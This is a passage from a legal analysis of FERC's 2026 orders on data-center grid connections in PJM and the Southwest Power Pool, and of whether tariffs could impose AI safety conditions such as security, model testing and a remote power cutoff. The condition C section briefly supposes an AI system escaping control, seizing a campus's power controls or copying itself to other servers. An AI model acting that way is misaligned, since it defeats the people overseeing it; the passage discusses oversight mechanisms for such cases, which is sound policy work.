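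FERC therefore required the eligible customer, usually the data center's utility or supplier, to take transmission service on the data center's behalf. It could choose among three kinds. Suppose a 500-megawatt campus sits beside a 400-megawatt plant:

- With network service, PJM plans the grid to supply the full campus. If that requires upgrades, the campus can start earlier on a temporary service that PJM may interrupt until the upgrades are finished.
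- With firm contract demand, the eligible customer reserves a fixed amount, such as the 100 megawatts that the plant cannot supply.
- With non-firm contract demand, it also agrees to a fixed limit, but PJM may interrupt the service.

The eligible customer must take transmission service even if the campus will never draw power from the grid, in which case it takes zero megawatts of service. Every co-located data center in PJM therefore has a customer responsible for it under a federal tariff.

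Two utility companies, Exelon and FirstEnergy, asked FERC to reconsider. The *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026), issued on June 18, revised some of FERC's reasoning and set aside part of the December order, but it kept the three services and settled many of their rates and terms. It also required the eligible customer to have control or protection equipment that keeps the data center within its limit when it uses contract demand or the temporary service.

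FERC justified its jurisdiction on narrow grounds. It reasoned that having a data center behind a generator's grid connection does not by itself remove that connection from federal regulation. Foley & Lardner noted that FERC left open the wider question of jurisdiction over connecting retail customers.

### Six orders instead of a national rule

On April 16, 2026, two weeks before Wright's deadline, FERC announced that it agreed with him about the urgency and intended to act. On June 18 it issued six show cause orders, which require a regulated company to defend its tariff or explain how to fix it. Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) lists the recipients: PJM, the Southwest Power Pool, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), and the grid operators for California, New York and New England.

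FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, gave two main reasons for avoiding a single national rule. She said that the regions had become too different, partly because some had already started to change their tariffs after Wright's letter, and that rules take a long time. FERC proposed a rule in November 2016 to open markets to small energy resources, and grid operators were still filing the required tariff changes nearly a decade later. The same process for another rule, on connecting generators, was unfinished five years after FERC's first notice. Swett expected the six separate proceedings to move much faster.

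Swett also wanted the result to be "legally durable." Separate tariff cases probably help, because FERC could act without adopting Wright's theory. Commissioner Judy Chang wrote that FERC was not pursuing the broad claim of jurisdiction in Wright's proposal, and hoped this would reassure the states. But she pointed out that formal tariff cases restrict private discussions between FERC and the parties, including state regulators, which would make it harder for FERC to gather facts informally.

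FERC suggested a higher threshold than Wright's 20 megawatts. FERC thought it reasonable to define a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer that meets all of these conditions:

- it is at a single site, even if the site has several connections to the grid;
- its peak demand is 50 megawatts or more;
- it connects to the transmission system at more than 69 kilovolts;
- it is not co-located with a power plant.

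A 40-megawatt data center would have come under Wright's proposal but falls outside this definition. PJM was free to propose a different definition. Several commenters had recommended a threshold of 50 megawatts, or one between 50 and 100. The threshold suits grid protection, but it would be an awkward way to decide which AI developers need supervision, because a company could spread its computers over several smaller sites.

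The law firm Steptoe groups the changes FERC wanted into five areas in *Accelerating Grid Access for Large Loads*. FERC asked for somewhat different things from each grid operator, but the main ideas were these:

1. Applications and studies. FERC suggested finishing each study within 60 to 90 days. Applicants would pay a fee they could not get back and meet stricter requirements as the study went on, which should discourage developers from filing requests for projects they may never build. The studies would also consider cheaper ways to get more out of existing lines.
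2. Costs. Grid operators would publish which upgrades large loads require and what they cost. Eligible customers would sign agreements to pay a minimum amount even if the data center used less power than planned or never opened.
3. Co-located loads. Other regions would consider services like the ones FERC had required in PJM. FERC left PJM's own co-location rules to the earlier case.
4. Flexible loads. A data center that is willing to limit its use of the grid at certain times could have access to similar services, even if it is not beside a power plant.
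5. Nearby generation. A new plant could connect faster if its owner agreed to match its output to the demand of a large load close by. FERC gave a distance of no more than two substations as an example.

The second area shows why FERC thought it had jurisdiction. Suppose a utility spends $300 million on lines for a 500-megawatt campus that never uses more than 100 megawatts. The utility still recovers the money through its transmission rates, so other customers could pay for lines they did not need. FERC's proposal would base the minimum payment on the 500 megawatts that the eligible customer requested. Chang supported the idea but warned that such payments might not protect other customers if nobody calculated the actual cost of serving the data center.

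### What FERC claimed and what it left alone

The PJM order contains three discussions of jurisdiction, and FERC acknowledged a state role in each.

| Subject | FERC's claim | Left to the states |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the grid | How to decide whether the grid can serve a large load, and which upgrades it needs | Terms of the retail sale, the choice of retail sellers, and the data center's siting and construction |
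| Paying for upgrades | Transmission rates, and practices that directly affect them | Dividing those costs among retail customers |
| Nearby power plants | The plant's connection to the grid, even if it is there to serve a data center | Planning the supply of power and choosing the mix of plants |

FERC's claim over the study process relies on *EPSA*, as Wright's argument did. The effect on rates is much easier to prove for FERC's claim, because the cost of the upgrades goes directly into a rate that FERC already regulates. Wright needed to show that connecting a customer affects wholesale prices, which depends on how much power the customer uses and whether anyone builds new plants to supply it. FERC also avoids the claim most likely to provoke a lawsuit, because a state can keep regulating the customer's contract while FERC regulates the study.

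On costs, FERC explained that it could protect only the buyers of transmission service, which are mostly utilities, and it expected states to protect households. It hoped that requiring grid operators to publish the cost of each upgrade would give state commissions the information they need to charge large customers for the upgrades they cause. FERC also wanted to see the agreements that utilities and data centers sometimes make about transmission payments, because a data center's guarantee to contribute to a utility's transmission revenue directly affects a federal rate.

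The law firm Van Ness Feldman, in *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration*, called the orders one of FERC's most explicit statements so far on its jurisdiction over service to large loads. But FERC wrote that it did not need to address its authority over other aspects of connecting large loads "at this time," so it neither adopted nor rejected Wright's theory. It also mentioned two earlier cases in which it had regulated the connection of wholesale customers to the transmission system. A data center is not a wholesale customer, but a later commission could cite those cases to claim broader authority.

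### How a federal duty reaches the data center

FERC's approach is to place a duty on the eligible customer, which then has to get the data center's cooperation. If PJM adopted the terms FERC described, the process for the 500-megawatt campus in Virginia would work roughly as follows.

1. The campus asks Dominion for power. Dominion, as the eligible customer, requests transmission service on its behalf.
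2. Dominion pays the fee and supplies information about the campus, including any similar requests that are pending for the same customer. The campus has to provide much of this.
3. PJM or the owner of the transmission lines, which here is Dominion itself, studies the request. The resulting report lists the necessary upgrades and estimates their cost and timing.
4. Dominion signs a transmission service agreement with PJM, which sets out the operating requirements. It also signs the agreement on minimum payments and provides financial security.
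5. Dominion cannot meet all these obligations alone, because it does not run the campus. It therefore writes matching duties into its own contract with the campus, subject to state law and regulation.
6. If the campus breaks the rules, PJM can enforce its agreement against Dominion. Dominion then has to enforce its contract with the campus.

FERC evidently expected federal and state arrangements to work together in this way. For instance, it said an eligible customer could count financial security the data center had already posted under a retail agreement, so nobody would have to post it twice.

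In June 2026, PJM proposed a similar division of work for cutting large loads' power use during shortages. Under its *CIFP Connect & Manage* (2026), states would develop the retail rules on which customers to cut first. Utilities and other suppliers, not PJM, would use those rules to divide each cut among individual customers and carry it out, and data centers would have to comply. While a state was still working on its rules, the utilities and suppliers would tell PJM whether they would join a voluntary procedure for use before an emergency. In October, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for curtailing large loads that do not bring matching new generation, partly because it intruded on state jurisdiction, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026).

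An exception arises where state law or a utility's voluntary offer lets a retail customer buy transmission separately from energy. The data center can then be the eligible customer itself and deal directly with the federal tariff. This is probably not the usual case, because most data centers take power from the local utility.

Some of the equipment in the PJM order closely resembles condition C, the power cutoff. FERC was concerned that PJM's tariff did not require the following:

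- hourly forecasts of a large load's demand, and telemetry, which is automatic measurement sent to the grid operator;
- monitoring equipment fast enough to record sudden changes in demand;
- a way for PJM to disconnect the load remotely, at the transmission customer's expense;
- limits on how quickly the load may change its demand, and rules for staying connected through brief disturbances on the grid.

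FERC also wanted these duties in the service agreement itself, because otherwise PJM might be unable to enforce them.

A safety authority could use much of the same hardware, but the legal justification would be different. FERC wanted remote disconnection to keep the transmission system reliable, such as in emergencies that might damage equipment. Under condition C, someone could order a disconnection because of what an AI model was doing.

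### Five votes, with different views of FERC's power

All five commissioners supported the PJM order, but they disagreed about how far FERC should go. Lindsay See emphasized restraint, quoting the limit on federal power in section 201(a) and describing large loads as a shared responsibility. The Supreme Court gave that provision little force in 1964, but See's reliance on it shows that at least one commissioner would be cautious about claiming jurisdiction over the connection itself.

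David LaCerte took almost the opposite approach. He wrote that FERC had shown considerable restraint, that its jurisdiction over transmission was very broad, and that he was ready to play "jurisdictional hardball." He cited *New York v. FERC* in support. *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026) reports that LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if the grid operators did not offer adequate ones, and that he called this a duty rather than a threat. He added that the federal government does not usually come up with the best solutions, and urged the grid operators to write their own.

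David Rosner focused on FERC's reliance on the states, which divide transmission costs among retail customers and issue many of the permits for new lines and plants. Chang invited state regulators to tell FERC if they thought even its preliminary findings went too far.

Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center Large Load Interconnections* (2026) explains that the orders apply only to the six grid operators and do not change FERC's standard transmission tariff. Swett estimated that the six markets cover nearly two-thirds of the demand subject to FERC's rates. Elsewhere, including much of the Southeast, utilities have no new federal terms to pass on to data centers. Swett encouraged utilities in those regions to propose their own changes and did not rule out a national rule later.

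### The grid operators' answers

FERC gave the grid operators 60 days to respond, but let them ask for up to 90 more if they were preparing their own tariff changes. With the full extension, the deadline is November 16, 2026, according to the National Law Review. FERC strongly encouraged them to use the extra time to file under section 205, which lets a utility propose its own terms. Under that section, FERC can accept a proposal that is just and reasonable even if it would have preferred something else.

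*Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) reported five sets of tariff changes by November 19. Ten days later, the investment newsletter article *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026) counted all six sets, filed between November 13 and 19.

PJM proposed to study large loads and new power plants together in a one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. FERC had suggested 60 to 90 days for studying a large load alone. Other operators focused on flexible demand, customers that bring their own generation, and publishing costs. MISO had said in July that it was preparing a faster study process for large loads and a "zero-injection" agreement, under which a generator would send no power into the wider grid (Climate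 Solutions Law, 2026).

FERC does not appear to have ruled on these filings by early December. It normally has 60 days to act on a section 205 proposal, so its first decisions could come in January 2027. If it finds a proposal inadequate, it can return to the section 206 proceedings it opened in June and set the terms itself, but it must first make a final finding that the existing tariff is unlawful.

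## Can a federally approved tariff put duties on the data center itself?

FERC gave its most direct answer so far on October 9, 2026, when it rejected most of a PJM plan to cut power to new data centers first during a shortage. FERC objected that parts of the plan placed duties on retail customers and chose which of them would lose power. Earlier in 2026, it had accepted a Southwest Power Pool service that also lets a grid operator curtail large loads, so FERC does not object to curtailing data centers in general.

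### Two auctions that fell short

Each of PJM's capacity auctions covers a later "delivery year," which begins on June 1. PJM aims to buy enough capacity to cover forecast peak demand plus a reserve. PJM (2026) told FERC in an August 13 filing that two auctions in a row had missed this target, even though both reached the maximum price the rules allowed. The shortfalls were 6,623 megawatts for 2027/28 and 6,831 megawatts for 2028/29.

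The second gap is a little under 5 percent of the target, or roughly the demand of 14 campuses like the one in northern Virginia. Gayed (2026) reported in *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* that only 525 megawatts of new plants and upgrades cleared that auction. Because the target includes a reserve, a gap of this size does not make blackouts certain, but it leaves PJM with less spare capacity when demand is unusually high or plants break down. PJM said the gap arose because developers can connect a data center faster than anyone can build a power plant to supply it. Its board expected large loads to add about 70 gigawatts of demand by 2038, according to National Law Review's *PJM's Proposal to FERC Targets Data Centers and Other Large Load Customers* (2026).

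### Could PJM refuse to serve new data centers?

PJM's independent market monitor wanted large loads to wait in a queue until there was enough generation and transmission to serve them. In November 2025 the monitor filed a complaint asking FERC to determine that PJM had the authority to deny transmission service to large loads it could not serve reliably. FERC rejected the complaint on March 23, 2026, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026).

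The complaint failed because the monitor did not show, as section 206 requires, that something was legally wrong with the existing arrangement. FERC found that PJM would not break any law or rule by lacking this authority. Reliability standards require PJM to work out how much capacity the region needs and identify any shortfall, but they do not require PJM to fix it. FERC added that rejecting an inadequate complaint was "unrelated to the gravity of the issues" the complaint raised. FERC did not rule that PJM could never have the power to refuse a large load.

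The complaint divided people who agreed about the problem. Consumer advocates from five states supported it, arguing that PJM's review of new connections was little more than a formality if PJM could not refuse them. New Jersey's utility board thought oversight by individual states would not be enough, because a large load in one state can affect costs and reliability across the region. The Natural Resources Defense Council and the Sierra Club also worried about data center growth, but objected that the monitor's request was vague and would intrude on state jurisdiction. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, opposed "rationing" connections and wanted PJM to bring power plants online faster and encourage data centers to be flexible.

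### How PJM's plan would have worked

PJM's board chose to let data centers connect and to cut their power first if supply ran short. PJM's members had voted on 11 proposals on this idea in June, but none won two-thirds support. The board's version, called Interim Resource Adequacy Service, would have started on June 1, 2027. It would have applied to new loads of 50 megawatts or more, and only in years when such loads had left the region short of capacity.

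The 500-megawatt campus in Virginia would have gone through roughly these steps:

1. The company that supplies the campus reports it to PJM for inclusion in a registry of large loads. Dominion, as the local utility, adds any information it has.
2. The campus's owner can "bring your own new capacity" by contracting with new power plants. PJM would count only capacity that was really new, that came with a commitment of at least ten years, and that had cleared one of its auctions. Suppose the owner secures 300 megawatts.
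3. Before each delivery year, PJM adds up the new large loads in Dominion's territory that lack matching capacity. The campus contributes the remaining 200 megawatts.
4. If PJM expects to run short of reserves, it orders Dominion to reduce demand by up to that total. It does this before calling on the customers it already pays to cut their use in an emergency.
5. Dominion carries out the cut under plans approved by the state. The campus might use less power or switch to its backup generators.
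6. PJM sets a maximum payment for the reduction. Dominion and its state regulator decide who receives the money and which customers pay for it, and a data center can waive its payment.

The plan would also have changed the capacity auctions. Starting with the 2029/30 delivery year, PJM would have left new large loads out of the demand it buys capacity for, unless they brought their own. This would have stopped those loads from raising capacity prices for households, but without that capacity they would have remained exposed to power cuts until they found new supply.

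PJM pointed out that many of the companies involved had already promised to do what the plan asked. Under the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which the White House introduced in March 2026, companies agreed to "build, bring, or buy" the generation they need. By August, 38 data center companies had signed, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. But the pledge is voluntary, and PJM wanted consequences for companies that did not follow it, which required a tariff that FERC would accept.

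### PJM's case for federal authority

PJM's lawyers knew that retail jurisdiction would be the main objection. They answered that PJM would tell each utility only how many megawatts to cut, and that the utility would decide which customers to cut under state rules. They relied on a 2004 FERC decision, which held that PJM determines the location, quantity and timing of a curtailment but not how the utility carries it out.

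They also drew on *EPSA*, the 2016 demand response case. In their view, PJM was regulating the wholesale market and the transmission system, while the states kept control of retail service. Pennsylvania and Virginia already have rules on reducing demand in an emergency, and PJM argued that it was leaving those rules in place.

Virginia's State Corporation Commission and the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, were working on a model retail tariff for the same kind of emergency and hoped to finish it by February 1, 2027. It would let utilities cut power to designated large customers or require them to use their backup generators. PJM cited this work as evidence that its plan and the states' efforts were compatible. But PJM wanted to cut power to large customers before using demand response, while the model tariff would allow this only after PJM had used every other tool, including demand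 response.

The wording of the proposed tariff also weakened PJM's argument. One provision required utilities to carry out PJM's orders "among the Eligible New Large Loads" in their territory. That phrase suggests Dominion could choose among data centers but could not cut a steel mill's power instead. This is hard to reconcile with a statement by PJM's lawyers elsewhere in the filing that states could use their own definitions of a large load to decide which customers to cut.

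### Why FERC rejected most of it

Retail jurisdiction was FERC's main objection. It wrote that several provisions "appear to place obligations directly on eligible new large loads," most of which are retail customers, according to Gayed. It also found that the plan would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed." FERC wrote that the Federal Power Act leaves retail sales "to the states alone," as quoted in SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026).

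FERC's two jurisdictional objections are related, but PJM would have to fix them separately. A tariff could place a duty on the data center without choosing which customers lose power, for example by requiring every large load to install a switch. It could also choose which customers lose power while placing every formal duty on the utility, as PJM tried to do in its eligible-load provision. A revised plan that changed only the party responsible would therefore probably still fail.

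FERC also thought the plan might be unduly discriminatory, Howland reported. Under the Act, utilities need a good reason to treat similar customers differently. PJM argued that new large loads were a separate class because they had caused the shortage, could avoid the cuts by bringing new capacity, and would receive payment. Some members of Congress had written to PJM to support treating data centers differently.

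PJM's different treatment of new and existing data centers is hard to justify. Suppose two identical 100-megawatt data centers open in the same county, one in May 2027 and the other in July. They would put the same strain on the grid during a heat wave, and their suppliers would have the same kind of network transmission service, but PJM would count only the second toward the cuts. PJM acknowledged that suppliers serving new large loads might have to reduce demand before other network customers. It could reply that the second data center arrived when the region was already short of power. That is a real difference, but FERC evidently doubted that it was enough.

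### What survived, and what PJM did next

FERC accepted PJM's definition of a large load and the registry, both effective October 12. It could accept these parts alone because PJM had agreed in advance to let FERC separate or modify the pieces of its proposal. PJM can still file a new version of the rest despite the rejection, as Gayed noted. Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026) called the surviving parts "two small pieces." They are a small part of PJM's plan, but they may matter more to anyone designing a safety condition.

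PJM's definition is in some ways wider than the one FERC suggested in June. It has no voltage threshold, and it includes existing loads and loads beside a power plant. It also treats a company's affiliated facilities within a one-mile radius as a single site. PJM adopted this test, which comes from FERC's rules on small power producers, to stop a company from avoiding the 50-megawatt threshold by dividing one campus into several smaller data centers. A company could still spread its computers over sites that are farther apart.

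The registry records where each large load is, when each part of it enters service, and which company takes transmission service for it. Suppliers must report this information, and PJM can ask utilities and transmission owners for more. The registry was also far more popular than the interim service. In a PJM poll, 82 percent of the 66 respondents thought registration was necessary to assign the cost of new capacity to data centers. The Energy Department similarly told FERC that tracking whether projects open, shrink or disappear would help PJM charge the right customers for new generation (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

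State regulators, utilities, the market monitor and FERC may see registry data, subject to confidentiality rules. PJM did not name a federal AI safety agency as a recipient, so such an agency would need some other basis for access. If it got access, it would have a list of nearly every large data center in PJM's region, but the list would not show which companies were training AI models there.

In late September, FERC accepted much of the design of PJM's companion plan to buy extra capacity, but suspended the plan until February 28, 2027, to examine who should pay. PJM then postponed an auction it had planned to open on September 30 (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). By early November, analysts thought PJM might buy as little as 630 megawatts instead of about 6,800, because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large loads (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop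 procurement plan reduces utility risks*). If the lower forecasts are right, PJM will probably have less need to cut anyone's power.

PJM does not appear to have filed a new version of the compulsory plan by early December. In August it had told FERC that, as part of its answer to the June show cause order, it would separately propose terms for large loads willing and able to limit their use of the grid. It filed that answer in November.

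### What the Southwest Power Pool did differently

PJM had argued that its plan resembled a service FERC had already accepted, the Southwest Power Pool's Conditional High Impact Large Load Service. That service is for utilities and other transmission customers that supply very large loads. As FERC described it in June, in a passage PJM quoted, the customer can receive power before the grid can provide firm service, which the operator cuts only as a last resort. In exchange, the Southwest Power Pool may interrupt the service until the customer has lined up enough generation or the necessary grid upgrades are finished.

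The Southwest Power Pool also created a process for studying a large load together with generation close to it on the grid. According to RMI, a clean energy think tank, FERC did not ask the operator to address standard service agreements and studies in June because these reforms already covered them.

Both arrangements let a data center connect early, make it accept a higher risk of losing power, and reward it for bringing new supply, but their legal structures differ.

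| | PJM's interim service | Southwest Power Pool's conditional service |
|---|---|---|
| How a load comes under it | Automatically, if it is new, large and lacks matching new capacity | Its transmission customer takes the service in order to connect sooner |
| Who has the duty | Formally the utility, but FERC thought some duties fell on the data center | The transmission customer |
| What the operator cuts | Retail customers' use of power, even if their supplier has network service | Transmission service that was conditional from the start |
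| Reason for the cut | A shortage of generating capacity across the region | Not enough generation or grid upgrades yet to give that load firm service |
| How the risk ends | The load brings new capacity, or the regional shortage ends | The customer qualifies for firm service |
| FERC's decision | Rejected | Accepted |

The third row is probably the most important for jurisdiction. FERC clearly regulates transmission service, including the order in which a grid operator interrupts different types of service. If Dominion buys interruptible service for a campus and PJM interrupts it, PJM is applying the terms of a federal product that Dominion chose. But if Dominion has ordinary network service and PJM tells it to cut data centers before other customers, PJM is ranking Dominion's retail customers.

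Whether developers had a choice is less clear. PJM could say its plan was voluntary too, because a developer could avoid the cuts by bringing new capacity or building elsewhere. A developer in the Southwest Power Pool may feel it has little choice if firm service is years away. Still, the Southwest Power Pool offered a new service alongside the existing one, while PJM would have attached a new burden to the service that new data centers' suppliers already had a right to buy.

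FERC's June order on data centers beside power plants in PJM used the same technique. According to the National Law Review, the order's interim and contract demand services are for customers "willing and able" to limit how much power they take from the grid.

### The argument that curtailment is a transmission matter

FERC arguably drew the line in the wrong place. PJM balances supply and demand across its whole region, so if Virginia lets data centers connect without enough supply and declines to cut their power in an emergency, households in New Jersey or Ohio may lose power instead. No single state can prevent this. On this view, deciding who bears the burden of a regional shortage is part of running the transmission system, which Congress gave to FERC.

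*New York v. FERC* and *EPSA* give this argument some support, because in both cases the Supreme Court upheld federal rules that affected retail customers. PJM called its plan a condition on taking transmission service, which would put it under federal jurisdiction.

The reply is that PJM can protect the grid without choosing which customers cut their use. It already has authority to order Dominion to reduce demand by 200 megawatts, and the grid is equally safe whether those megawatts come from a data center or from a hundred smaller businesses. The choice between them is a question of fairness and cost among Dominion's retail customers, and states have always decided such questions. *EPSA* does not help PJM much, because the customers in that case had volunteered to reduce their demand.

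A narrower plan might have a better chance. PJM could give Dominion a larger share of any regional power cut because its territory has more new demand without matching supply, and let Dominion and Virginia decide who loses power. FERC could treat this as a rule about utilities' use of the transmission system. Virginia would then have a strong incentive to write retail rules that cut power to data centers first, but PJM could not make it do so.

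### What this means for a power cutoff

PJM's experience suggests that the parts of condition C would fare very differently in a federal tariff:

- **Reporting that the site exists.** This is the easiest part. FERC has accepted a registry that depends on reports from suppliers and utilities. The operator could probably ask them to record whether a large load has a working remote switch, because it needs to know what it can disconnect in an emergency.
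- **Installing the switch.** FERC has already supported requiring disconnection equipment through the transmission customer. A rule that placed the duty on the data center directly would invite the objection that defeated PJM's plan.
- **Accepting disconnection in exchange for faster service.** The Southwest Power Pool's conditional service is a good precedent for this, at least when the reason for the cut is the condition of the grid.
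- **Disconnecting a named retail customer that has not agreed to it.** FERC rejected something milder than this in October, since PJM would not have named individual data centers. A condition of this kind would need state action or some other federal power.

Voluntary service is seriously limited as a way to impose condition C because it reaches only companies that want to connect early. A developer can avoid the switch by waiting for firm service or by building an off-grid power plant. The Southwest Power Pool's right to interrupt the conditional service also ends once the customer has the supply and upgrades it needs, while a safety authority would want the cutoff to last as long as the site operates.

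## Could a federal tariff carry an AI safety condition?

PJM's plan failed mainly because of whom it tried to regulate, but the purposes for which FERC may regulate are also limited. If Virginia law let the 500-megawatt campus buy transmission separately from energy, so that the campus itself was the eligible customer under PJM's tariff, FERC would have jurisdiction over that service. It would still need a reason grounded in the Federal Power Act to put a duty about AI in an electricity tariff.

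No court has ruled on a federal tariff with an AI safety condition. The closest decisions suggest that FERC could use one to prevent grid problems, including some that poor security might cause, but not to supervise AI itself.

### What sections 205 and 206 cover

Sections 205 and 206 are both about rates. Section 205 requires a utility's charges, and the rules "affecting or pertaining to" them, to be just and reasonable. Section 205(b), in the text published by FindLaw, prohibits any "undue preference or advantage" and any unreasonable difference in rates, service or facilities between places or classes of service. Section 206 covers any "rule, regulation, practice, or contract" that affects a rate.

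A utility that files new terms under section 205 has to justify them. If FERC wants terms that no utility has proposed, it has to use section 206, which puts the burden of proof on FERC or whoever filed the complaint, according to OpenJurist's *16 USC 824e*. FERC also needs evidence to support the replacement terms, as the Congressional Research Service (2001) explained. To impose condition B on PJM, FERC would have to prove that PJM's rates or practices were unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory because nobody was testing data centers' AI models, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would show that.

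### Employment discrimination and the "public interest"

The Federal Power Act mentions the "public interest" many times, and preventing an AI disaster is surely in the public interest. The NAACP and several other organizations made a similar argument in 1972, when they asked the Federal Power Commission to ban employment discrimination by the companies it regulated. Their rule would have required each company to file a written equal opportunity program and would have let workers complain directly to the commission. The commission refused because it saw itself as an economic regulator with no jurisdiction over hiring.

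The Supreme Court agreed in *NAACP v. FPC* (1976) that the commission could not adopt a rule against employment discrimination. The justices accepted that ending discrimination was an important national goal and that Congress could have given the commission this job. But they held that the words "public interest" in a regulatory statute are "not a broad license to promote the general public welfare" and take their meaning from the statute's purposes. The main purpose of the Federal Power Act was to encourage plentiful supplies of electricity at reasonable prices, and nothing in the Act or its history suggested that Congress also meant it to address employment discrimination.

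The commission could still consider what discrimination cost electricity customers. A utility that has to give a worker back pay for breaking the law pays twice for the same work. The justices thought the commission should stop the utility from passing that cost on to customers, as long as a court or the responsible agency had determined the amount. Justice Lewis Powell added that some of the costs the lower court had listed, such as the inefficiency of demoralized workers, were too speculative to count.

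This exception would do little to support an AI safety condition. Transmission rates recover the utility's costs, which do not include a data center's losses from a theft or a failed safety test. The strongest case for using it involves the cost of new lines for a campus that closes early because of its owner's AI safety problems. But the campus could also close because its owner ran out of money, and a minimum payment agreement of the kind FERC wanted in June would protect other customers in both cases. If a financial guarantee can solve the problem, FERC would struggle to justify requiring inspections of AI models.

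A footnote in the decision offers more support for such a condition. The Supreme Court pointed out that the Federal Communications Commission had adopted employment rules for broadcasters, which could be justified by that agency's obligation to ensure that programs reflected the tastes and views of minority groups. Nobody had argued that the power commission needed similar rules to promote energy production at reasonable rates. A regulator can therefore address an outside subject if its own work requires it. To impose an AI safety condition, FERC would have to show that the condition was necessary to keep rates reasonable or the grid reliable.

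### How far "practice" stretches

FERC tested the limits of section 206 after California's electricity crisis in 2000. The state had created its grid operator, CAISO, by statute, and in January 2001 the legislature replaced CAISO's board with five members chosen by the governor. Soon afterwards a state agency became a major buyer in CAISO's market. FERC concluded that the board was not independent, and in 2002 it ordered CAISO to replace the board by a method FERC had designed. It argued that the way a utility chooses its board is a "practice" affecting rates.

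The D.C. Circuit threw out the order in *California Independent System Operator Corporation v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2004). The court held that section 206 reaches practices that "directly affect the rate or are closely related to the rate," but not remote matters that might eventually influence it. It reasoned that a broader reading would let FERC choose a utility's chief executive or tell it how to rent office space. The judges relied partly on a 1931 Supreme Court decision that federal power over railroads' "practices" did not include the number of workers on a train. They also doubted that Congress chose FERC for its knowledge of corporate governance, which securities and corporate regulators oversee.

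By this standard, an AI company's testing program looks even less like a "practice." CAISO's board oversaw a wholesale electricity market, whereas the company's evaluators would test a product with no direct connection to electricity rates.

The D.C. Circuit left FERC some indirect influence. FERC had defined what counted as an independent system operator, so it could refuse to recognize CAISO as one. In an earlier case, FERC had refused to approve a power-pooling agreement among utilities unless they removed rules that denied some members certain privileges. Indirect pressure may have been enough in California too. FERC later recounted that in 2005 CAISO proposed a new board selection process involving a search firm and industry participants. But unlike the utilities, which had to file their pooling agreement with FERC as a rate, an AI company does not have to file its testing program with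 FERC.

The end of *Chevron* deference probably does not weaken the 2004 decision. The judges used the *Chevron* framework but found the statute clear enough to reject FERC's reading without deference.

### Condition A: guarding the building

A security standard is plausibly connected to the grid. An intruder who took over a campus's control systems might be able to switch off 500 megawatts of demand almost instantly. Under the Southwest Power Pool's limit of 20 megawatts a minute, the same campus would normally take 25 minutes to shut down fully. FERC could argue that a transmission customer should ensure that only authorized people can operate equipment that causes such large changes in demand.

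An opponent would answer that condition A is meant to protect model weights, and that its guards and staff vetting would have little effect on transmission rates or reliability. Stealing a copy of the weights does not change how much power the campus draws. The opponent could add that Congress has already decided how FERC should deal with security, since FERC oversees mandatory cybersecurity standards for the grid under a different part of the Act.

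The best version of condition A would therefore apply to every large load, whether or not it runs AI. It would cover circuit breakers, backup power, cooling controls and any software that can quickly start or stop large amounts of computing. FERC could defend the condition as a way to prevent sudden changes in demand. It would give model weights some protection if they were on the same network as the power controls, but a company could easily put them on separate networks.

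### Condition B: testing the models

Independent testing is the hardest of the three conditions to justify. A supporter could argue that a dangerous model might attack the grid, for example by finding weaknesses in a utility's software. The concern is serious, but such a model could attack from servers anywhere in the world, and the harm would also depend on who used the model and how well the utility had protected itself. A court would probably treat the risk to the grid as one of the remote effects that the D.C. Circuit excluded in 2004.

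A better argument for such a condition rests on how training uses electricity. During a large training run, thousands of chips can start and pause together, which makes the site's demand rise and fall sharply. A tariff could require advance notice of these runs, a forecast of their power use, and a test of how the site behaves electrically. FERC has already supported hourly forecasts and monitoring equipment for large loads.

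This would be a reasonable grid rule, but it would lose almost everything that makes condition B a safety condition. The test would measure changes in megawatts, not whether the model could help someone build a weapon. It would also not affect the decision to release a model.

### Condition C: cutting the power

FERC has already accepted remote disconnection equipment for large loads, so the difficult issue is when someone may use it. Supporters of condition C would want to use it if an AI system escaped its developer's control.

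Sometimes that would also be a grid emergency. If the AI system had taken over the campus's power controls and the staff could no longer follow the grid operator's instructions, cutting the power would protect the grid. But the system might instead copy itself to another company's servers while the campus's power demand stayed the same. An opponent could fairly say that this was not an electricity problem and that FERC had no authority to decide whether it justified a shutdown.

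FERC could avoid this objection by leaving the decision to disconnect a site to a court or another agency. A tariff could require the transmission customer to arrange the disconnection when one of them lawfully orders it. The tariff would cover only the practical details, such as who operates the switch, how quickly demand must fall and who pays. These details matter to the grid because suddenly losing 500 megawatts of demand can itself cause problems. *NAACP v. FPC* is a rough analogy, since the power commission could act on the cost of discrimination after the responsible agency had made its own decision. No court has applied that reasoning to a power cutoff, however, and this approach would work only if another authority had the power to order one.

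### Could a tariff single out AI?

If PJM imposed these duties on a 300-megawatt AI campus but not on an aluminum smelter of the same size, the company taking transmission service for the campus could claim undue discrimination under section 205(b). FERC had a similar concern in October about PJM's plan to cut power to new data centers first.

FERC has said that a discrimination claim depends on the facts of each case, including the type of customer and the service requested, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Southwest Power Pool's rules for large loads are a good example of what FERC will accept. FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions, Subject to Condition* (2026) lists several electrical differences that the operator gave as reasons for a separate category:

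- **Speed.** Large loads can raise or lower their demand very quickly, sometimes too fast for conventional monitoring equipment to record.
- **Predictability.** The operator cannot always forecast their demand from the weather, the season or the time of day.
- **Sensitivity.** Their equipment may react badly to small problems with the quality of the power.
- **Concentration.** A lot of demand at one site strains the nearby grid, especially on lower-voltage lines. The threshold for those lines is therefore only 10 megawatts.

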